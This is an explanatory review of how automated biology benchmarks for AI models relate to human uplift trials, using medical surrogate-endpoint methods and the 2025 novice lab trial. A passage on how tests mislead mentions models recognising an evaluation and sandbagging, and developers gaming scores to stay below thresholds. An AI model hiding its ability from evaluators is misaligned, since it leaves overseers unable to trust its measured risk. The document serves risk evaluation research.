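# Calibrating automated capability tests against human uplift trials

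## What automated capability tests and human uplift trials measure

Uplift is how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task, compared with people who have only other resources such as the internet. AI developers and governments want to measure it for tasks that could contribute to an attack, above all in biology, where vaccine research and weapon-making require many of the same skills. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. A dangerous-looking answer therefore doesn't count as harmful uplift if anyone could find it with a search engine.

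In a human uplift trial, people attempt a task with or without the model, and the experimenters compare the results. This measures uplift directly but takes months. An automated capability test has no human user. A program gives the model a set of tasks and scores the output by a fixed procedure. The most common kind is a benchmark, a standard question set that different organisations can run on different models. Automated tests are quick, and most decisions about new models rest on them, but they measure what the model can do by itself rather than how much it helps people. Calibration means establishing how much measured uplift corresponds to a given test score, and with how much error.

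### Two biology benchmarks

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, list the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench among the three public benchmarks that developers used most often to assess biological risk.

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists write and review the questions, which are meant to test practical knowledge that a web search won't find. The version SecureBio ran in April 2026 had 322 questions, many with images, on isolating viruses, altering their genes, growing tissue cultures and working out why an experiment failed. The test excludes general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous.

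Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements about it, and the model must select every true one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the scoring rule, known as exact match. A question earns one point if the model selects all the true statements and no false ones, and zero otherwise. For example, if two of six statements are true and the model selects both plus a false one, it gets zero for that question. The overall score is the average across all questions.

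Under this rule, tossing a coin for each statement would succeed on average once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. The rule also means evaluators don't have to grade free text, which is difficult to automate. The UK's AI Security Institute once used a language model to grade long written protocols. Human experts then marked down more than 70% of a sample that the model had passed as feasible, according to *Long-Form Tasks* by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink.

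The research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, in 2024. It covers the ordinary research work of finding papers, reading figures and tables, looking things up in databases, handling DNA sequences and correcting protocols. Its questions are multiple choice with a single right answer. People who assess dangerous capabilities usually run only a few of its parts. One of these is ProtocolQA, which has 82 questions according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Its makers altered or removed a step in published laboratory protocols. The model reads about the failed result and chooses the correction from a list. Another part, SeqQA, consists of formulaic exercises on biological sequences.

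Ho and Berg think the virology test is much more informative about risk than LAB-Bench. They argue that LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general, and that a malicious person could look up the correct version of a protocol. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), who made the benchmark, concede in *LABBench2* that the original used multiple choice to make grading easier and that some of its framing was unrealistic. They hired specialists with doctorates, or working towards them, to write most of the successor's questions, many of which require open answers. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and the kind of task.

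### Expert baselines and elicitation

Evaluators usually compare a model's score on such a test with human specialists' scores, because the score means little on its own. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that on multiple-response tests like the virology one, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields. Exact-match scoring keeps that average low, but it is still far above chance.

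Human baselines are less reliable than they look in a chart. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the average human at 40% on a set of 350 SecureBio virology questions, while *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which came out the same month and covers the same models, puts the average expert at 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The two documents also label the expert baseline differently for a harder version of ProtocolQA, a set of 108 short-answer questions taken by 19 scientists with doctorates. Both report 54%, but the model card describes it as the expert consensus and the other paper as the 80th percentile. The median expert scored 42%.

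*ABC-Bench* (2026) chose biology PhDs with two years of programming as its experts, but acknowledges that "expert" has no agreed meaning. SecureBio notes that its experts often answer only some of the questions. What it means for a model to beat the experts therefore depends on who took the test, which questions they answered and how the answers were scored.

The model's own score depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Refusals are the most obvious obstacle, because an evaluator who counts them as wrong answers will underrate a model that often refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about unpublished protocols, the model scored 48.4% with refusals counted as failures and 63.5% after adjustment for them.

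Evaluators therefore switch off the filters that block biological requests, and sometimes test a "helpful-only" variant that lacks the trained habit of refusing. The software around the model also affects scores, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives separate scores for the model without Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Minor formatting errors can also distort scores. Reflection AI found that certain models copied a dollar sign from the answer template into their replies, and the scoring program treated clear answers as missing until the team removed the sign.

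### The two-arm trial and its three scores

The simplest uplift trial has two groups, called arms. Experimenters recruit the kind of people they are worried about, such as novices with no laboratory training, and randomly assign each person to an arm. One arm gets the model, while the control arm can use the internet but not the model. Both arms work on the same task for the same length of time, which can be several weeks. Random assignment makes the arms similar on average in talent and background, so a difference in results too large to be due to chance must come from access to the model.

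Search engines now include AI, so keeping the control arm free of it takes some care. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI-written summaries. Trial designs also vary, and this study used two. The researchers assigned 47 participants with technical backgrounds to one condition each, while ten others alternated between working with and without models, so that each served as their own comparison.

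If the experimenters also run the model by itself on the same tasks, they have three numbers:

- The **model-alone score** is what the model achieves with no human user.
- The **assisted score** is what people achieve when they can use the model.
- The **control score** is what comparable people achieve without it.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend collecting all three scores: control, assisted and model-alone. Uplift compares only the assisted and control scores, whereas a benchmark supplies only the model-alone score. The model-alone score can also differ from the assisted score. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than the novices using them.

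A different problem is that a trial without a control arm can't measure how much a model adds to the internet. Reflection AI gave ten novices its Beam model and ten others a rival, Kimi K3, and asked each for a written plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The mean score was 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group, and the median was zero in both. Nobody worked with the internet alone, so the trial only compares the two models. The low scores do put an upper limit on the benefit, since a group's average gain cannot exceed its average score. But one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points, so with ten people per group even that limit is uncertain.

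### Stating uplift as a number

Suppose 100 people attempt a task with a model and 100 without, and 30 of the first group succeed against 20 of the second. Write a for the assisted score (0.30) and c for the control score (0.20). There are three usual ways to state the uplift:

- The **difference** is a − c, here 10 percentage points.
- The **risk ratio** is a / c, here 1.5. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness.
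- The **odds ratio** compares the odds, meaning successes divided by failures. With the model the odds are 30/70, or 0.43, and without it 20/80, or 0.25. The ratio is 1.71.

The choice matters more when tasks differ in difficulty. The middle row of the table is the example just given, and the other rows add a harder and an easier invented task.

| Task | Control score | Assisted score | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
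|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 1.5 | 1.52 |
| Middling | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 | 1.71 |
| Easy | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 1.5 | 6.00 |

All three tasks have the same risk ratio, but with the model, one more person in a hundred completes the hard task and thirty more complete the easy one. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare and moves further from it as success becomes more common. Reading an odds ratio of 6 as "six times as many people succeeded" is therefore badly wrong when success is common.

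Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the plain ratio a / c, partly because it allows comparison between studies that use different units. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning sign that the model has made possible something that was impossible before. A high control score, on the other hand, limits how large the ratio can be. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic had set a danger threshold of five times an internet baseline of 25%, which would require a score of 125%. A score that high is possible only if the scale runs past 100%, and Anthropic had not said whether it did. Reporting the control score next to the ratio avoids most of these difficulties.

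Chance also affects the measured difference. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval around the 10-point difference runs from about −2 to +22 points. That range includes both no effect and a doubling of the success rate, which is one reason good trials need many participants.

### Why the cheap test stands in for the trial

The argument for using a benchmark as a proxy, a cheap measurement in place of the outcome one cares about, is that a model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to teach a novice to do it. With proper elicitation, a poor score would then allow a rule-out, the inference that the model gives no dangerous uplift. Ho and Berg accept this inference but call good scores highly ambiguous. Even with a high-scoring model, a novice may not know what to ask or may lack the manual skill to carry out correct advice.

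Cost is also part of the case, though a smaller part than one might expect. In a February 2026 essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti puts the cost of the large 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices, which he helped to run, at $1.9 million. He estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, about 50% more than the trial.

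Automated tests save money through reuse, because once the questions exist, evaluators can run them on every new model for little more than the price of computing. Spread over ten models, the virology test costs about $40,000 per model. Righetti cautions that if a benchmark is valuable mainly for showing that models remain below experts, and models pass the experts within months, its short useful life brings its yearly cost closer to a trial's. Most of a trial's cost is also fixed, so adding a second model for participants already recruited is fairly cheap. Staff are scarcer than money, and the 2025 trial took four people more than a year.

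### How models passed the experts

Until early 2025 the rule-out often worked, because models did worse than specialists on many of the harder tests, but models then closed that gap. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reported that GPT-4o matched the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's score as 37.6%, and OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reported that o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, against an expert average of 79%.

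The change was uneven. In August 2025, the models in the gpt-oss card, including o3, still scored below the median scientist on the short-answer version of ProtocolQA. But developers could no longer rely on low scores for reassurance. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, saying that it could not clearly rule out the risk they were meant to address.

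Newer models have since surpassed those scores. GPT-5.5 reached 52.0% on the virology test in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken it, and GPT-5.6 Sol then outscored every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 57.8% when refused questions were excluded, the highest score SecureBio had seen.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are close behind. In November 2026 Reflection AI ran 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions of the test's new version. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts. GPT-6 Astra also outscored an expert at the 80th percentile on TroubleshootingBench, by 48.4% to 36.4%. OpenAI built that test from unpublished protocols so that the answers could not have been in models' training data, and is considering retiring it.

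## Deciding what a test score is meant to predict

When models scored below specialists, ruling out uplift was often enough. Models now outscore specialists, so conclusions from a benchmark rest on stronger claims, which need more evidence. "This test predicts uplift" can mean four different things, which the table illustrates with invented numbers.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
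| Rule-out | The model scores below 20%, so it gives novices no dangerous uplift. | Trials of low-scoring, fully elicited models, large enough to exclude a dangerous uplift |
| Ranking | Model B scores higher than model A, so it gives more uplift. | Trials of several models on the same tasks with the same kind of participant |
| Size | A model that scores 50% raises novices' success rate by 10 points. | Enough such trials to fit a curve, and a check on models left out of the fit |
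| Change | Training raised the score by 10 points, so uplift rose by 4. | Trials before and after the score moves, for each way of moving it |

Rule-out needs the least evidence because it concerns only low scores, but it assumes that a model can't help much without the knowledge in the test. A trial that finds no significant difference may just be too small, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing. Before the trial starts, researchers name the largest uplift they would tolerate. They then check whether the results exclude anything larger.

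A test may be able to rule out uplift without being able to rank models by it. Suppose novices fail mostly because they handle cells clumsily. A model that knows no virology won't help them, but a model that knows twice as much as its predecessor won't help them any more than the predecessor did. The nearest real case is the large 2025 laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which used models chosen for their high scores on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and questions about DNA cloning. Of the 77 novices with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The trial showed no clear benefit from the models, but with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could still have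 more than doubled the success rate. Participants could also switch between models, so we can't rank the models from this trial.

A test can rank models correctly by uplift even if it gets the size of the uplift wrong for every model. Suppose controls score 10% and the model alone scores 60%. Uplift would be 50 points if novices submitted every correct answer the model gave, but only 20 points if they reached 30%. The novices Zhang and colleagues studied often scored lower than the models alone, but were still 4.16 times as accurate as the controls. The size of the uplift also depends on the task. In both of the Anthropic comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues list, Claude Opus 4 gave more uplift than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The ratio of assisted to control score was 2.5 for Opus 4 and 1.5 for Sonnet 3.7 on plans to acquire bioweapons, but 1.82 and 1.32 on reconstructing a virus.

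Even an accurate curve of uplift against score can give wrong predictions when someone changes a model's score but not its usefulness to novices. A developer could train a model on thousands of questions in the format of the virology test, which would raise its score without making it better at teaching. Reflection AI's fix for the stray dollar sign, a harmless example, raised some models' scores without making them any more useful to a novice.

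Equal changes in score can also differ in importance. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to estimate each question's difficulty together with each model's ability. They found that many tasks no longer distinguished between models, and that recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, bear on real-world risks. An average over all tasks hides where those gains occurred.

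### Construct validity and predictive validity

In psychological testing, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and predictive validity if its scores forecast a separately measured outcome. A driving theory exam can be an excellent measure of how well people know the rules of the road but still predict crashes poorly. Conversely, a test of general reasoning might predict uplift in biology without containing any biology, because general ability helps a model both score well on the test and assist people with biology tasks.

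Calibration requires predictive validity, which only outcome data can establish. Construct validity also matters because it gives a reason to expect the prediction to hold when models change. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, reports widespread gaps in construct validity and makes eight recommendations for closing them.

A trial's outcome is itself a proxy for biological risk. In the 2025 trial, novices worked on a virus that laboratories use to carry genes, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. A working group convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Concordia AI (NTI, 2026) notes that evaluations can support conclusions about a model's capability, its safeguards or human uplift, depending on their design. None of them measures biological risk directly. A well-calibrated benchmark therefore predicts what a trial would find,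 and drawing conclusions about a real attack requires a separate argument.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing part of that step by measuring uplift on pairs of tasks, one a safe substitute and the other closer to the real concern. In the main text, they ask for an R² above 0.25, so that results on the substitute account for more than a quarter of the variation in the other task. In the appendix, they ask for a correlation of 0.25, a much weaker standard that corresponds to an R² of about 0.06.

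### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. They want to know whether a treatment helps patients live longer, but measuring survival can take years. So they often use a surrogate endpoint, which *Informed decision-making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) defines as a biological marker or intermediate result intended to substitute for the clinical outcome.

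The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how a plausible surrogate can mislead. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Doctors regarded these as a warning of sudden death and had drugs that suppressed them. Investigators randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that drugs could suppress their extra beats, so the treatment worked in every participant by the surrogate measure.

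The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that in the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug groups and 16 in the placebo groups. The investigators could not explain the mechanism.

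Statisticians call the extreme form of this problem the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate measure, and patients with better surrogate values generally do better, yet the treatment harms the patients who receive it. In AI safety, the corresponding mistake would often involve lowering a score. Suppose a developer removes virology papers from a model's training data and its score on a virology test falls sharply. The developer might conclude that the danger is gone, even though the model can still help novices with the general laboratory skills they lack.

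### The Prentice criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. A test for whether treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test for whether treatment affects the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. Prentice required that S predict T, that any effect of Z on S carry through to T, and that S capture the whole of the treatment's effect. In simplified form, the last requirement is

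P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Knowing which treatment a patient had must not help predict the outcome once the patient's surrogate value is known. The arrhythmia drugs failed this requirement because they affected survival in some way other than by suppressing extra beats.

For AI, Z is the model a person has access to, S is that model's test score and T is whether the person succeeds at the task. The equation requires two models with the same score to help people equally. The equation would fail if one model asked novices what they could see in the dish while the other answered in jargon, since a multiple-choice test doesn't measure that difference. Researchers could check for such failures by running a trial with two models that score equally but explain things very differently.

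Proving the equation holds is much harder than finding a violation, because a small trial can easily miss a remaining difference. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, calls the Prentice criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

### Association across patients and across trials

In most validation work in cancer research, researchers now ask whether patients with a better surrogate value live longer, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve survival more. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) use two examples from breast cancer in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* to show that the answers can differ.

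When patients receive drugs before surgery, doctors sometimes find no remaining cancer in the tissue they remove, a result called a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of later relapse, other such events or death (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across the trials, a treatment's effect on the complete response rate barely predicted its effect on those later events (a trial-level R² of 0.03).

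Disease-free survival, the time until relapse or death, was a much better surrogate for overall survival in HER2-positive breast cancer. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, the trial-level R² was 0.85. It also gives results years sooner, because it takes about six years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die, but 13 years for a fifth to die.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why an association across patients may not carry over to treatments, and each has a counterpart in AI:

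- **Confounding.** Healthier patients tend to do well on both measures whatever the treatment. In an uplift trial, able participants may both get better answers from the model and have steadier hands, so a link between good answers and success doesn't prove that a better model would raise the success rate.
- **Direct effects.** A drug may affect survival without acting through the surrogate. A model may help novices by encouraging them to start a difficult task, or hurt them by being confidently wrong, and a benchmark may miss both.
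- **Changes in treatment.** Doctors who see a poor surrogate result may switch to more aggressive therapy, which weakens the link with survival. Developers who see a high score may add stricter safeguards, so that the highest-scoring model gives the public the least help. A fair comparison needs the same safeguards, or none, in both the test and the trial.

An association across treatments can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease worsened was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to the growing number of effective treatments that patients could receive afterwards. A curve fitted to chatbot users could become outdated in the same way once novices have agents that run searches and check DNA sequences for them.

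### The surrogate threshold effect

Even when the association is strong, researchers need to know how much a treatment must change the surrogate before they can conclude that it also affects the true outcome. This minimum is called the surrogate threshold effect. To find it, they plot the results of many trials, fit a line and draw a band around it that should contain 95% of new results. The threshold is the point where the lower edge of the band rises above zero. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* applied this method to blood-pressure drugs and found the threshold less sensitive to measurement error than the trial-level R².

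The same calculation works for test scores, except that a safety evaluator also needs the upper edge. Suppose, purely for illustration, that trials of many models give this line:

predicted uplift = 0.5 × (score − 20), with a band of 10 percentage points either way.

At a score of 40%, the predicted uplift is 10 points and the lower edge of the band is zero, so evaluators can conclude that a model scoring above 40% gives some uplift. If they regard 15 points as dangerous, they can rule out dangerous uplift only for scores below 30%, where the upper edge is below 15. Between 30% and 40%, the test supports neither conclusion. More trials would usually narrow the band, but how to act on a score in that range is a matter for release policy.

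### Where the medical analogy breaks

The biggest obstacle is having too few trials. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, puts the minimum for trial-level validation at ten. The study had only two, so it divided the patients by region into 28 groups and treated each as a small trial. Uplift researchers can't use this method directly. A leukaemia drug's effect on the surrogate can vary between regions, but a model has the same benchmark score whoever uses it, so dividing the participants adds no new scores. Researchers need more models, or separate scores for separate tasks.

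Models are also related to one another. Developers build each model on the data and methods of their previous one, and rivals train on much of the same internet. Ten models may therefore provide far less information than ten independent treatments. Models also tend to improve at everything together, so almost any benchmark looks like a good predictor when researchers compare old models with new ones.

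New models also replace old ones quickly. Cancer researchers can use a validated surrogate for years on drugs of the same class, but Hong and colleagues had to add GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to their eight-week trial while it was running. Anyone comparing the trial's result with a benchmark score must first decide which model's score to use.

AI researchers have an advantage over doctors because they can run a test on the same model hundreds of times and measure its score very precisely. Most of the uncertainty is in the human results.

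### SecureBio's evidence hierarchy and correlates of uplift

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the kinds of evidence that AI increases biological risk. Theoretical arguments are at the bottom. They drew the first researchers and funders into the field, but they won't persuade a sceptic. Automated tests come next, followed by real-world uplift studies, with actual attacks or near misses at the top. Even after an attack, it might be hard to prove that AI was decisive, because the author expects the first attackers to be people who could almost have done it alone. Demonstrations, such as one alarming transcript, have no tier of their own because the author sees them as a way of presenting evidence.

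Medicine ranks surrogate endpoints by the strength of the evidence supporting them, using a hierarchy that *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints* credits to Ciani and colleagues. The weakest support is biological plausibility, followed by a consistent association in observational studies, and then by randomised trials in which changes in the surrogate go with matching changes in the final outcome. Most biology benchmarks are still supported only by plausibility, but a benchmark could move up the hierarchy if researchers compared it with enough uplift trials. Automated tests can therefore differ greatly in the strength of the evidence behind them.

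SecureBio lists seven ways in which tests mislead, and they undermine different claims. Poor elicitation does most damage to rule-out claims, because a determined user may get more out of a model than the evaluator did. A model may also recognise the test and hide its ability, which is called sandbagging. A developer that wants to stay below a regulatory threshold has a motive to game the test by holding the score down. Answers that leak into the training data raise the score instead, and can put a weaker model above a stronger one.

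Estimates of how large uplift is, or how it changes, can be wrong if the test has poor construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to measure. They can also be wrong if usefulness rises sharply once ability passes a threshold. Coding agents became widely useful soon after they were just good enough, and a biology score might likewise rise slowly while usefulness rises quickly. Once models score near the maximum, a test can't show further progress, but evaluators can keep a continuous record by introducing a harder test before that happens. Evaluators also have more reason to keep a test's questions private the closer it comes to real weapons work, which means fewer outsiders can check it.

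SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an easily measured immune response that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* tests such measures with the Prentice criteria and comparisons across trials, and a correlate of uplift would have to pass similar checks.

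Researchers start with detailed records of how participants used the model during a trial. They identify where its advice led people into a common mistake or helped them avoid one, then look for benchmark tasks that test the same point. If no such task exists, they write one. They then check whether differences between models' scores on those tasks match the differences in uplift. SecureBio expects a benchmark that correlates with uplift to cost about a tenth as much as a trial, and developers could use it before release.

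In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the transcripts of the 2025 trial and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so missing hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Researchers can turn such mistakes into test questions. But a reader of SecureBio's essay pointed out that researchers can infer a higher success rate from a newer model's better answer only if they assume that the participant would have understood the answer and carried it out.

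### The objection that only trials count

Some critics argue that benchmarks don't measure the obstacles an attacker would face, so only studies in real laboratories can show whether AI raises the risk. SecureBio agrees that uplift studies are stronger evidence but replies that researchers might manage one a year, not one for every model release. Rejecting benchmarks would also remove much of what developers now rely on. In Ho and Berg's count for Epoch AI, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

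A human uplift trial may also fail to detect a real effect if it has the wrong participants, too little time or a task that is too hard. SecureBio considers only the 2025 trial large enough so far, and that trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial uplift.

The reply about release schedules is convincing up to a point. The argument from cost is weaker, because LAB-Bench cost more than the 2025 trial, and Righetti's essay for METR suggests that experienced teams could run trials faster without losing rigour. But a shortage of trials doesn't make a benchmark valid. Heart doctors also had no quick way to measure survival, yet extra heartbeats were still a poor surrogate for it. Developers need benchmarks between trials, but they also have to run some trials to check whether those benchmarks work.

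The US Food and Drug Administration accepts pathological complete response as grounds for accelerated approval, but requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. An AI developer could make a similar compromise by releasing a model on the strength of its scores and running a trial afterwards. This is easier to defend for a model that stays on the developer's servers than for an open-weight model, because the developer can restrict a hosted model if the trial goes badly but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

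## Comparing benchmark scores with a laboratory trial

The main check of biology benchmarks against physical work is the 2025 laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in synthetic biology. The models in the trial had high benchmark scores, and most forecasters expected them to help novices a lot. The trial found no advantage on its main measure and signs of a modest one on other measures. There are several competing explanations for why the models helped less than expected.

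### Design of the 2025 trial

The researchers recruited 153 adults around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the model arm and 76 to the internet arm.

Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence:

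- **Micropipetting** means measuring out very small volumes of liquid, and served as a warm-up.
- **Cell culture** means keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations.
- **Molecular cloning** means assembling pieces of DNA into a larger molecule.
- **Virus production** meant getting cells to make a harmless virus.
- **RNA quantification** means measuring how much of a genetic molecule a sample contains.

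The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, and the primary outcome was completing all three. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a procedure and pick the materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production.

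The model arm could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The organisers blocked AI tools on the control arm's devices and network. Both arms could read online forums but could not post on them or ask other people for help. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to an arm.

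The scientists who judged the results didn't know which arm a sample came from. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed those from different arms together. The researchers registered the primary outcome in advance and counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having finished.

### Results by task

The table gives success rates for all 153 participants, with the difference in percentage points and its 95% confidence interval.

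| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | +4 (−9 to 17) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | +14 (−2 to 28) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −3 (−15 to 9) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | +6 (−5 to 18) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | +4 (−6 to 13) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

Every interval includes zero. Cell culture came closest to a clear result. If the models made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time (P = 0.059). The model arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the model arm and 62.5% of the internet arm succeeded (P = 0.025). That result is less certain than it appears because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the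 number of tests.

Success rates ignore partial progress, so the researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the model arm than of the control arm reached each step except the last step of cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17 steps rather than 21 of 22.) Anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones, so the results for the steps are not independent. A statistical model that allows for this gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that access to AI helped people get further.

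Finally, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a single analysis, in which the result on each task influences the estimates for the others. They estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. The analysis gave an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all.

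The same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks combined, although fewer people in the model arm finished them. The estimate is above 1 because it also draws on the tasks on which the model arm did better. The researchers turned to pooling because so few participants had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than one from an analysis planned from the start.

### What forecasters expected

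Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The table shows median predictions for completing all three core tasks. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Group | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
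|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, but they expected the smallest proportional benefit, with a ratio almost the same as the pooled estimate of 1.32. Their main mistake was underestimating how hard the work is for beginners. Their medians are imprecise, though, because there were only 17 virologists.

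The trial's organisers had also expected a large effect. To decide how many people to recruit, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the model arm would complete the core tasks. They assumed that models would raise the success rate for cloning from 58.5% to 85.5%, but for cell culture only from 53% to 58%. In the trial, cell culture showed the largest gain and cloning showed none.

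It's hard to say how much of this optimism came from benchmarks. Another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives some idea of how seriously experts take them. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The other abilities presumably account for some of the increase. In his essay for METR, Righetti writes that the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmark results alone.

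The trial changed forecasters' minds only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey by Parry and colleagues, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% succeeded without them, the forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

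### Laboratory skills that benchmarks leave out

One explanation for the disappointing result is that benchmarks don't test what laboratory work requires. A model can answer questions about cell culture without having to keep a dish sterile or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, because people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they learned things from watching someone do the work that they could not learn from text.

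The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Cell culture relies heavily on tacit knowledge, yet the model arm had its largest advantage there, and more than half of the internet arm managed it without a teacher. A chatbot ought to be most useful in cloning, where participants must analyse DNA sequences and choose materials before they do anything by hand. But the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others but were no quicker to request the right ones, which fits the wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts.

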